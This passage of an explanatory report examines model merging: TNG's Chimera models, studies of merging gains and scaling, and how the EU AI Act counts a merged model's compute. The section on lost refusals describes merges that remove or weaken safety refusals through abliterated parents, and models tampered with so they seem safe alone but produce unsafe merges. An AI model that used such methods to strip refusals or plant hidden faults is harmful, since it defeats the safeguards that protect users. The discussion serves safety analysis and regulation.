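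### TNG's Chimera models

In April 2025 TNG Technology Consulting, a German software consultancy, released one of the largest public merges, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera. It has 671 billion parameters and combines two models from DeepSeek. One parent, R1, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The other, V3-0324, usually answers directly and uses far fewer tokens. TNG wanted a model that reasoned as well as R1 but took less time.

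The two parents descend from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so their weights correspond. Both are mixtures of experts, in which a router picks a few sub-networks (the routed experts) for each token. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), TNG's paper on the method, the Chimera takes its routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. The routed experts hold the great majority of the parameters, so the Chimera is mostly R1 by parameter count.

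The general method is linear merging, except that each tensor can have its own shares. The published Chimera is the simplest case, with every share either 1 or 0. TNG also built many variants with shares in between. The program processes all 91,991 tensors in the model files one at a time and saves the result in the parents' format, so any software that runs the DeepSeek models can run the merge. TNG did no training after the merge.

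TNG tested its variants mainly on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, and on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. It reported that the Chimera performed at roughly R1's level with about 40% fewer output tokens. Nearly all the variants worked, which is surprising for models assembled this way. As R1's share grew, some properties changed gradually and others appeared quite suddenly.

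TNG tested whether a variant reasoned like R1 by starting each of the variant's answers with the marker that opens R1's reasoning. It then counted how often the variant produced the closing marker before moving on to a final answer. This measures a habit more than an ability, but it was a sensible test because that habit is what makes R1 slow.

In July 2025 TNG released a second version, R1T2, with a newer edition of R1 as a third parent. TNG said R1T2 was about 20% faster than the original R1 and more than twice as fast as the newer edition. The speedup again came from shorter answers.

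The Chimera is far from the typical hobby merge, but a hobbyist with a large enough disk could have done the merging step at home. At one byte per parameter, reading both parents and writing the result means moving about 2 terabytes, which takes a little over half an hour on a drive that handles a gigabyte per second. Running the finished model at a reasonable speed would have required a data-centre server. One of TNG's two test systems had eight Nvidia H100 chips with 94 GB of memory each, and the weights alone would fill most of the 752 GB total.

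## What merging adds to a model's abilities

TNG's first Chimera performed at roughly the level of R1, one of its two parents. A summed-parent rule would assign it about twice R1's training compute, and a single training run with that much compute would normally produce a better model than R1. Adding up the parents' compute makes sense only if merging adds as much ability as a single run with the combined compute could have produced. Researchers have found that the gain from merging depends mostly on how much training the parents share.

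### Random fine-tunes of one base model

Many tests of merging use parents that researchers trained for clearly separate jobs, whereas hobbyists merge whatever they find on Hugging Face. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested the hobbyists' situation. They downloaded twelve fine-tunes of each of four base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B). The fine-tunes include models for maths, finance and medicine, and one that, judging by its name, rates offers from the television show *Shark Tank*.

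For each base model, the researchers merged 15 random groups of two fine-tunes, 15 of four, and so on up to ten, as well as all twelve together. They scored every merge on 16 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense.

They compared six methods. Task arithmetic and TIES work as described earlier. Model Stock averages the fine-tunes and pulls the result towards the base model, more strongly when the fine-tunes disagree. The other three treat each layer's changes as a matrix and split it into independent directions. TSV-Merge keeps only the strongest directions from each parent and removes the overlap between them. Iso-C gives every direction the same strength. Subspace Boosting strengthens the weak directions, and they used it on top of task arithmetic and TIES.

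The table gives the average change from the base model's score, in percentage points. The base models averaged 55.3%.

| Method | 2 parents | 4 parents | 6 parents | 12 parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
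| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six methods, was the only one that helped reliably. It beat the base model in about half of the two-parent merges, 88% of the four-parent merges and every merge of six or more parents. This is surprising because the parent fine-tunes scored 1.1 points lower than the base model on average, and only a quarter of them beat it. Averaging many fine-tunes probably cancels much of the damage that narrow training does to general ability.

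TSV-Merge and Iso-C made models worse, and the losses grew with the number of parents. The largest loss, 8.8 points, came from an Iso-C merge of all twelve Llama 3.1 8B fine-tunes. Hitit and colleagues found that these two methods moved the weights several times further from the base model than the other methods did, and they suspect that the merges left the region in which the base model works well. Distance can't be the whole explanation, since task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting stayed close to the base and still lost 4.5 points with two parents.

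A gain of one point is small next to what more training would bring. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most from plain task arithmetic, with merges of ten fine-tunes scoring 1.6 points above the base model's 56.9%. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted, ten times the compute adds about 19 points near the middle of the scale, so 1.6 points is about what a fifth more compute would add. This estimate is rough, because the curve describes MMLU-Pro and the 1.6 points are an average over 16 tests, but it is far below the tenfold increase in compute that a summed-parent rule would count.

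Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four base models. This comparison is doubtful because they put the best fine-tune of Qwen3 8B at 58.1%, yet report that a third of that model's fine-tunes beat the base, which scored 58.8%. So the fine-tune they used as the best can't have been the best. The comparison with the base models doesn't have this problem.

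Merging worked better when the parents had been fine-tuned for clearly different tasks. In a side experiment, a merge of mathematical and medical fine-tunes did almost as well in each subject as a merge of only that subject's specialists. An average over 16 tests can also fail to show a new combination of skills, such as solving maths problems in Japanese, which was Sakana AI's goal. Someone who wants two particular skills in one file may therefore gain far more than a point from merging. Even then, the skills come from the parents' fine-tuning, which usually accounts for about 1% of their compute.

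### More parents, smaller gains

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked for a scaling law for merging, like the one that links loss to compute in ordinary training. They started from seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and trained nine specialists from each: five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in coding. They made 10,866 merges by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and measured each merge's loss on text that the specialists hadn't seen. The average loss fitted this formula closely:

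L(N, k) = F(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

N is the number of parameters in the base model, k is the number of parents, and b is a small constant. F(N) is a floor, the loss that remains however many parents are merged. A(N) / (k + b) is the excess above the floor, which shrinks as parents are added. Bigger base models have a lower floor and usually a smaller excess.

The 1/k comes from averaging. Each parent's task vector has a part shared by all the parents and a part unique to that parent. Averaging k task vectors keeps the shared part and reduces the variance of the unique parts to 1/k of its original value. Once the unique parts have averaged out, adding more parents brings no further improvement.

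If b is close to zero, the excess is A with one parent and A/2 with two. The second parent therefore removes half of the excess, and all later parents together can remove at most the other half. In the measurements, merging six specialists gave about 90% of the improvement from merging all nine.

The summed-parent count has no such limit. The merge of fourteen small fine-tunes described earlier has twice the count of a seven-parent merge. By the formula, its excess loss is A/14 instead of A/7, a difference of only a fourteenth of a single parent's excess loss.

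The base model affects loss much more than the merging method does. With nine parents, the average loss was 0.74 for merges of the 0.5-billion-parameter models and 0.43 for merges of the 32-billion-parameter ones, while with eight parents the four methods were within about 2% of each other. Wang and colleagues also tested Llama merges on ordinary benchmarks, where scores levelled off even sooner, at around three parents. They don't claim that benchmark scores follow the formula exactly.

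The merges performed nearly as well as a single model fine-tuned on all the specialists' data at once, and merging took almost no computing time. A merge of fine-tunes is therefore a fairly good substitute for one larger fine-tuning run on the same base model. That is useful to a hobbyist, but it adds nothing to the pre-training.

*Model Merging Scaling Laws* builds on *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), which covered models of 1 to 64 billion parameters and merges of up to eight parents. In the earlier study, merging worked better when the parents came from a base model that could already follow instructions well, and it consistently improved performance on unfamiliar tasks.

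### What happened with older models

The gains can be larger than a percentage point when the parents are weak all-rounders and strong specialists. *Model-GLUE* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) collected 16 models from the Llama 2 generation, most with about 7 billion parameters, and found twelve similar enough to merge. On six tests of reasoning, maths and coding, a merge of four specialists averaged 43.9%, about five points more than the best single model of the twelve, which averaged 38.7%. The best merge from the whole pool of twelve reached 43.6%, so tripling the pool brought no further gain.

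These merges performed better than their parents across a range of tasks, but did not beat specialist parents in their own fields. The merge from the pool of twelve models solved 39% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, while one maths model in the pool solved 59%.

Zhao and colleagues got their best result, 54.4%, by putting a router in front of that merge and the four models they couldn't merge. This was 5.6 points above the best of the 16 models. The router passes each question to one complete model, so the system keeps several sets of weights instead of averaging them.

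They also found that sharing a base model doesn't always make a merge work. Merging Llama 2's chat version with Vicuna, another chat model, gave a better model than either. When they merged it with CodeLlama, none of six methods beat the better parent, and some of the merges were much worse. CodeLlama also descends from Llama 2, but its developers had continued pre-training on code, which moves the weights much further than ordinary fine-tuning does. CodeLlama had more training behind it than Vicuna but made the worse merge, the opposite of what summing the parents' compute would suggest.

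Merging methods have improved since then. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that merges models one component at a time, in the order the components process input. At each step, the method runs sample text through the partly merged model so that later components can compensate for errors in earlier ones. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on models with up to billions of parameters, so the figures from 2024 and 2025 may understate what a careful merge can do today. But the method aims to preserve the parents' abilities, and a merge that did this perfectly could still be far weaker than a model with several times the training compute.

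When fine-tunes share a base model, the base model's compute is a much better guide to the merged model's ability than the parents' summed compute. The quality of the fine-tunes also matters, but adding more than about six makes little difference.

### Why separately trained models don't average

Parents with no common base avoid the double counting, but their plain average usually doesn't work at all.

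A tiny network shows why. It has two inputs, x and y, and two internal units. In network A, the first unit passes on x, the second passes on y, and the output is 3 times the first minus 5 times the second:

output of A = 3x − 5y

In network B the units have swapped places. The first passes on y and the second x, and the output weights have swapped too, so B also computes 3x − 5y. Now average the two networks position by position. Each unit passes on half of x plus half of y, and both output weights become (3 − 5) / 2 = −1:

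output of the merge = −(x + y)/2 − (x + y)/2 = −x − y

The parents compute the same function, but averaging them produces a different one. For x = 1 and y = 0, both parents give 3 and the merge gives −1. Ten units can be arranged in 3.6 million orders, and a layer in a real language model has thousands of units.

Order isn't the only thing that can differ. Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each token should draw on the others, and it multiplies two matrices together, the query matrix and the key matrix. If someone multiplies every number in the first by c and divides every number in the second by c, the product stays the same and so does the model's behaviour. Maurya and colleagues work out what happens when the original and the rescaled version are averaged. The merge's attention scores are the parents' scores multiplied by

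(1 + c)(1 + 1/c) / 4

This is 1 for c = 1, as it should be. It is 1.125 for c = 2 and about 3 for c = 10, which would badly distort the model. Fine-tunes of one base mostly avoid these problems because they start with the same arrangement and change it very little.

Separately trained models can be rearranged so that they match. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) look for changes that leave each model's behaviour intact, such as reordering units or rotating the internal coordinates. They adjust both models by gradient descent, the usual training procedure, until mixtures of their weights work well. They measure success by the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights. They reduced it almost to zero for language models with 160 million parameters and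 got small barriers for models with billions.

This weakens the common-base requirement, and a rule for merges shouldn't depend on that requirement being permanent. But a barrier of zero means only that the merge is about as good as its parents. If two equally good models took the same compute to train, the summed compute of a zero-barrier merge would be twice that of either parent, but its ability would be roughly the same.

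### Branching from a partly trained model

The best evidence for counting the parents' compute comes from designs in which developers plan from the start to combine the models. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) trains one model for part of the compute budget, copies it, and trains each copy on a different kind of text, such as court opinions or web pages. It then either averages the copies' weights or runs several copies side by side as an ensemble and averages their predictions. For comparison, it also trains a single model on all the text, with the same total number of training updates.

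They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is hesitating between, so lower is better. With eight copies of 1.3 billion parameters each, and on the kinds of text used in training, the results were:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Single training run | 14.2 |
| Plain average of the copies | 18.0 |
| Weighted average of the copies | 13.4 |
| Ensemble of the copies | 13.0 |

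The ensemble beat the single run, and the plain average was clearly worse. The weighted average also did well, but Li and colleagues chose its weights separately for each kind of text, favouring the copies that predicted that text best. The 13.4 figure therefore comes from several merges, each tailored to one kind of text, and no single merge is necessarily good at all of them.

The shared phase was essential for averaging. When the team skipped it, the averages had perplexities in the thousands, even though all the copies started from the same random numbers. Averaging worked best when the shared phase took about 60 to 70% of the budget. The copies also needed to train on different subjects. When the team divided the text among them at random, even the ensemble had a perplexity of 17.4, much worse than the single run with the same total compute.

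In a larger experiment, an ensemble drawn from 64 copies matched a single model that had used 2.5 times as much compute. Total compute can therefore understate what a combined model can do. However, the single model had 1.3 billion parameters and the 64 copies had 22.4 billion in total, so this approach used less training compute but needed much more storage. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) describes a follow-up in which a set of small experts matched conventional models with far less compute.

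Later designs combine the copies into one mixture-of-experts model. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) keeps parts of each copy as separate experts, averages the rest, and then trains the whole model together. This joint training requires someone to have all the data in one place. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement so that hospitals and companies, for example, could contribute to a model without handing over their records.

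FlexOlmo starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters, which the team trained on a trillion tokens. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a new expert, training it on private data for 50 billion tokens while the original public expert stays frozen. Training every new expert alongside the same frozen one makes it possible to combine them into one model later.

Shi and colleagues compared a version with four experts (public text, maths, educational text and code) with several alternatives. The scores are averages over 24 tasks:

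| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Plain average of the separately trained models | 39.6 |
| Maths specialist alone | 42.5 |
| Ensemble in the style of Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| Single run with the same compute and half the data | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Single run with twice the compute and all the data | 51.5 |

Plain averaging again did poorly, producing a model weaker than the maths specialist alone. FlexOlmo did slightly better than the single training run with equal compute and clearly worse than the one with double the compute. Compute here means what the developers used after training the public model.

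A second test compared a three-expert version of FlexOlmo, built from a stronger starting model, with OLMo 2 7B, a conventional model that had received the same amount of further training. FlexOlmo scored 52.8 and OLMo 2 scored 49.8. But FlexOlmo needs about 2.5 times as much computation per token when in use, so some of its advantage comes from running a bigger model.

These designs show that the total compute actually spent on training can predict a combined model's ability quite well, provided that its developer planned the split. A regulator who ignored the branches would miss training that added to the model's ability, but one who summed the parents' totals would overcount. The full FlexOlmo has eight experts, and its developers trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens altogether. Each expert has 1.05 trillion tokens in its history, so adding up eight parents would give 8.4 trillion, six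 times the true amount.

There is much less evidence about combining finished models that share no training. Zhao and colleagues put a router in front of Llama 2's chat version and CrystalChat, which differ in architecture, starting weights and training data. The pair scored 43.8%, against 45.9% for the better model alone, although the pair did come out ahead when the router had more elaborate instructions. Because a router only chooses between models, the system can at best have the right model answer each question. For parents like these, the summed compute accurately records how much was used to train them, but the better parent is still a safer guide to what the combination can do.

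### Lost refusals and inherited faults

It is roughly true that a hobby merge of fine-tunes of one base is no more capable than its parents. But it can still behave worse than they do, so the test scores don't show that it is harmless. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the weights, as any other training does, and merging can preserve, weaken or remove its effect.

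Often it survives. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merges of well-behaved Llama 2 fine-tunes, in ten different pairings, still refused practically every request in a standard set of harmful ones. One bad parent can change this. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, who found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. (An aligned model is one that behaves as its developers intended, which here includes refusing harmful requests.)

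Such parents are easy to include by accident. Each of the four pools that Hitit and colleagues used contained at least one "abliterated" model, the hobbyist term for a model modified to remove its refusals, and the Qwen3 8B pool had two. None of the 16 tests measured whether a merge still refused harmful requests, so a merge could gain a point on the tests and lose some of its refusals without anyone noticing.

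Merging two models trained for safety can also undo part of that training. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* describes merges of two versions of Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. One version had learned to recognise harmful requests and the other to refuse them. In the merges, the refusal training overwrote the recognition training. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that someone can tamper with a model so that it seems safe by itself but produces an unsafe merge.

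Much of this arguably doesn't matter. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests merges between a chat model and its own base model, which has had no safety training. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed (60 to 62% for Qwen2.5 7B). The paper concludes that such merges add no new risk, since anyone can already download the base model.

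This argument is persuasive for a merge of a chat model with its own base, where every ability in the merge was already available without refusals. It is weaker when the parents have different skills. If one parent is highly capable in a dangerous subject but refuses requests about it, and the other has little capability in the subject but refuses nothing, the merge might have the capability without the refusals. Testing is needed to find out whether it does. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends testing safety at several levels of capability, because a merge can behave well on easy tasks and worse on harder ones.

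Counting training compute would not reveal any of these faults. Removing a model's refusals (abliteration) doesn't change its size or its pre-training data, so replacing one parent with an abliterated version hardly changes a merge's summed-parent count.

A threshold could help indirectly if everyone above it had to test their models for safety. But a summed-parent rule would select merges for testing by how many parents they have, which is nearly the opposite of how they should be selected. At 10^25 FLOP, the rule would cover a merge that averages fourteen 8-billion-parameter models, where one abliterated parent makes up a fourteenth of the average, but not a merge of two, where that parent makes up half.

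## How the European Union counts a merged model's compute

The EU AI Act places its duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Act's effect on a merge therefore depends on how much training compute the merge has and whether the person who made it is a provider. The European Commission's guidance defines compute broadly, counting the training behind all the merged weights. Its test for who becomes a provider is much narrower and seems designed for fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a hobbyist who merges two models would ever have to add up the compute.

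### What the Act leaves open

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that a model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

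The Act gives little detail on how to count compute. The 10^25 figure refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, says this includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, but doesn't list merging. Another recital says people may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when this makes them providers.

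The European Commission's guidelines are meant to fill these gaps. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the law and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. In practice, a provider who disagrees with them would have to be ready to go to court.

### From the April draft to the July text

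In April 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, put out a working draft for comment, titled *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The draft already had a rule for combined models. If someone creates a model by combining smaller ones, or by starting from existing parameters, the compute that trained the originals counts towards the new model's total. The draft's example of combining was the mixture of experts, which fits designs such as Branch-Train-MiX but not the many mixtures of experts that developers train in one piece. The draft didn't mention merging.

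The AI Office also proposed a rule for downstream modifiers, meaning people other than the original provider who change a published model. If the original was already a systemic-risk model, a modifier would take on the systemic-risk duties by using more than a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original was below the threshold, the AI Office proposed a sum test, based on whether the original's compute plus the modification's passed 10^25 FLOP. The test would apply only if the modifier knew, or reasonably ought to have known, the original's compute. The AI Office proposed this test because nobody would have assessed the original for systemic risk, so any such risk in the modified model would otherwise go unexamined.

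The European Commission published the final version, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on 18 July 2025. Under paragraph 121, when someone creates a model by combining weights, "for example via model weight merging or model weight averaging", the estimate should include the compute used to train those weights. Erben and colleagues had asked regulators for specific guidance on merging, and this is nearly all the guidance there is. The Commission also dropped the sum test for modifiers.

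| Question | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Does the compute behind combined models count? | Yes, with mixtures of experts as an example | Yes, with weight merging and averaging as examples |
| When is a model probably general-purpose? | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^23 FLOP |
| When does the modifier of an ordinary model become a provider? | Modification above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Modification above a third of the original's compute |
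| When does the modifier of a systemic-risk model become a provider? | Modification above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Modification above a third of the original's compute |
| What if a modification takes an ordinary model past 10^25 FLOP in total? | The modifier has the systemic-risk duties | No separate test |
| When does a provider's change to its own model create a new model? | When the change uses more than a third of the relevant threshold | Only with a new large pre-training run |

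The one-third test is now relative to the original model. The European Commission's reason is sensible: fine-tuning a large model takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same data, so people who work with large models would reach a fixed limit first. Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP for an 8-billion-parameter model and 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP for a 70-billion-parameter one. Under the April draft, only the larger model's fine-tuner would have become a provider. Under the July test, neither comes close to the limit, since fine-tuning the larger model takes less than a thousandth of the compute needed to pre-train it on 15 trillion tokens.

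The Commission describes one third of the original model's compute as an "indicative criterion" for whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It expects modifications that use that much compute to cause such a change, but acknowledges that few reach this level today. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also describes the threshold as relatively high.

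A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute has to use a substitute limit, which is a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3 × 10^22) for an ordinary model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. The substitute can be stricter than the normal limit. For the 8-billion-parameter model with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training, the normal limit would be 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about seven times the substitute.

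Dropping the sum test also left a gap. Suppose an original model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and someone trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification is only 22% of the original. The April draft would have given the modifier all the systemic-risk duties, but under the July criterion the modifier isn't a provider at all, even though nobody has assessed the original for systemic risk. This can happen with any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

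A downstream modifier who meets the one-third test becomes the provider of a model whose cumulative compute includes the original's, and the Act presumes systemic risk if that total is above 10^25 FLOP. For a merge, the summed compute of all the parents therefore matters only after the modifier is found to be a provider.

### Changes since July 2025

The guidelines do not seem to have changed since 2025. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates guidelines on general-purpose models to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another. But the features it describes, including the 10^23 FLOP criterion and the open-source exemptions, are the same as in the 2025 text, so it is more likely to have the date wrong than to describe a revision.

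An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus changed the Act in July 2026. None of the changes that Mayer Brown lists affects how providers count compute. Most concern other parts of the Act, and they include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and a ban on apps that undress people in pictures.

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, according to its service desk for the Act, and its FAQ describes this as something it must do when technology requires it. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

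### A company's own merges

The guidelines are clearest about companies that merge their own models. The European Commission recognises in paragraph 23 that distillation, compression and merging make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. It therefore treats everything a provider does, or has someone else do, after a large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. A company that makes five fine-tuned versions of its base model and merges them still has one model, with one set of documentation to keep up to date.

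Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that earlier working documents also applied the one-third threshold to a provider's changes to its own models. Without that rule, a company can keep improving a model for years without legally creating a new one. The law firm sees a possible advantage for older models, since a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and later versions might share that extension.

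The lifecycle rule prevents much of the evasion that a summed-parent rule is meant to stop. If a company splits its training into branches after pre-training and then merges them, the branches all belong to the same model, and their compute counts toward the total under paragraph 121. Branches that contractors train on the company's behalf count too. None of this requires treating hobbyists as providers. It is unclear how the rule applies when a company merges models from two separate pre-training runs, because each run starts its own lifecycle and the guidelines don't explain which one the merged model belongs to.

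### Whether a shared ancestor counts twice

Paragraph 121 tells providers to include the compute of the merged weights but doesn't specify how to count it. For the merge of two 8-billion-parameter fine-tunes, a provider could claim to follow the paragraph by adding the parents' totals, which gives about 1.45 × 10^24 FLOP, or by counting the shared pre-training run once, which gives about 7.3 × 10^23.

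The guidelines let providers estimate compute with an error of up to 30%, but counting a shared ancestor twice instead of once can double the estimate. For a provider whose merged model is near 10^25 FLOP, this choice could determine whether the systemic-risk duties apply.

Counting the shared ancestor's pre-training compute once seems the better interpretation, though this is an inference. The Act refers to computation "used" for training, and the pre-training run happened only once. The European Commission also tells providers, as a general rule, to account for all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the ancestor's pre-training contributed to the merge as a single run. Even when the Commission counts compute that left no direct trace in the model, it counts only operations that someone performed. For example, if a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains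 on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

Paragraph 121 mentions averaging, so a literal sum would apply even to checkpoints averaged within a single training run. For A.X K2, which averages six checkpoints, this would count the shared training repeatedly and multiply the model's compute nearly sixfold. The Commission probably didn't intend this, but it could have ruled it out by adding that shared training counts only once.

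### Why distillation counts for so little

Developers can also build on an existing model through distillation, in which they train a student model to imitate a more capable teacher, often using text the teacher generates. Under paragraph 122, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. This contrast with merging is easy to miss because the guidelines call the teacher a "parent model".

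Suppose a 70-billion-parameter teacher, pre-trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, writes 10 billion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes:

2 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP

Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter student on that text takes another 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP. Distillation therefore adds about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP to the student's total, which is 0.03% of the teacher's pre-training compute. If the text is publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it doesn't count either. But if the developer then merged the student with another fine-tune of the same base, the total under paragraph 121 would also include the compute from the other fine-tune's full training history.

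The European Commission gives no reason for this difference. The threshold is supposed to track what a model can do, and a small student can learn a good deal from a much stronger teacher. A second fine-tune of the same base usually adds very little to a merge's general ability, as experiments by Hitit and colleagues showed. A possible defence is that a merge contains weights from its parents' training, whereas the teacher contributes only its output to a student, but this concerns the contents of the file rather than the model's ability.

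The exclusion is also an exception to the Commission's general rule, because the teacher's training clearly contributed to the student's capabilities. The Commission has evidently accepted that it can't count all the compute behind a capability, so a narrower rule for merges would not be strange either.

### One third of what?

The one-third test is harder to apply to a downstream modifier who merges models, because it compares a modification with an original model, and it isn't obvious which part of a merge is the original and which is the modification. The Commission discusses modification mainly as further training on additional data, and its sentence on merging is in a separate annex about estimating compute. Two ways of reading these passages together are plausible, but both are inferences.

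On the narrow reading, only the modifier's own compute counts. Someone who downloads two fine-tunes and averages them uses 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP, and the limit is about 2.4 × 10^23. Even Sakana AI's search through a thousand recipes, at around 4 × 10^18 FLOP, would fall far below that limit. A hobbyist would almost never become a provider by merging models, and would have no reason to add up the parents' compute.

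On the broad reading, the modification includes the second parent's training, because that training is part of what the modifier added to the first parent. Two parents of the same size usually took similar amounts of compute to train, so the modification's compute would be about 100% of the original model's, and almost every such merge would exceed the one-third threshold.

The broad reading also depends on the shared ancestor. If the pre-training run counts only once, it already belongs to the original, and all that the second parent adds is its fine-tuning. For two 8-billion-parameter fine-tunes whose fine-tuning took 1% of their pre-training compute, the possibilities are:

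| What counts as the modification | Compute | Share of the original | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The merging step | 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP | About 2 parts in 100 trillion | No |
| The second parent's fine-tuning | 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 1% | No |
| The second parent's whole training | 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 100% | Yes |

So the ordinary hobby merge passes the test only if the second parent's training counts and the pre-training run counts twice.

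For ordinary models, meaning those below the systemic-risk class, the narrow reading fits the guidelines better. The Commission defines their training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", and the second parent's training updated the parameters of a different model, before the merge existed. The provider's duties also support the narrow reading. When someone who modifies an ordinary model becomes a provider, their documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content need to cover only the modification. Averaging two files uses no data, but on the broad reading the person who did it would have to summarise the training data of a model they didn't train, and its developer may never have published that data.

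The Commission's aims also support the narrow reading. According to its FAQ, modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", and the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without heavy regulation. Treating most people who merge two models as providers would defeat that aim.

The case is less clear for systemic-risk models. The European Commission defines their training compute as the cumulative amount, and paragraph 121 includes merged weights in that amount. A regulator could argue that the same definition applies to the modification. If that argument succeeded, merging two fine-tunes of a downloadable model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP might make the hobbyist a provider. The Commission would then presume that the merge is also a systemic-risk model, because the original was one.

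The broad reading also has a practical flaw, because someone has to decide which parent is the original. Suppose one parent is a lightly fine-tuned model and the other has continued pre-training worth half the base model's compute, as a code model might. If shared training is counted once, a modifier who produces the same merged file has added about 50% if the first parent is the original, but under 1% if the second is.

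Merges of merges are even harder to account for. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, advises modifiers to track their changes, since several small ones could together produce a new model. That is reasonable advice for a company that repeatedly fine-tunes one model, but in a hobby lineage with 34 generations, dozens of people may have made one change each, and none of them controls the total.

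Paragraph 121 concerns a model that someone "created" by combining weights, so a third and harsher possibility is that the Commission would regard a merge as a new model instead of a modified one. The merge's maker could then be a provider simply for having developed it, and the one-third test would not apply. The guidelines don't explicitly rule this out, but it would fit badly with the Commission's reassurances to people who build on existing models.

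### Ways out for a hobbyist

The Act may not apply to someone who makes a merge at home, regardless of the model's compute count, because it covers only those who supply a model in the course of a commercial activity. Offering the model for free doesn't by itself exempt them, since the definition includes free supply, and the European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. Living outside the EU doesn't exempt them either.

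The guidelines don't explain where a hobby ends and commercial activity begins. A person who merges role-play models in the evening and earns nothing from them probably counts as a hobbyist. TNG would find it harder to claim this, because it is a consultancy and its free Chimera models could count as part of its business. Both of its Chimera models came out before 2 August 2025, so if TNG does have duties for them, it has until August 2027 to comply.

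A provider of an ordinary model can also use the open-source exemptions. These remove the duties to keep technical documentation, to inform companies that build on the model and to appoint an EU representative. The provider must still have a copyright policy and summarise the training content. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for access. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model.

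A merge can fail the licence condition because of one parent. The Commission doesn't accept a licence as open-source if it allows only non-commercial use or requires special permission once a service has more than a certain number of users. If one parent has such a licence and its terms carry over, the merge can't be open-source under the Act.

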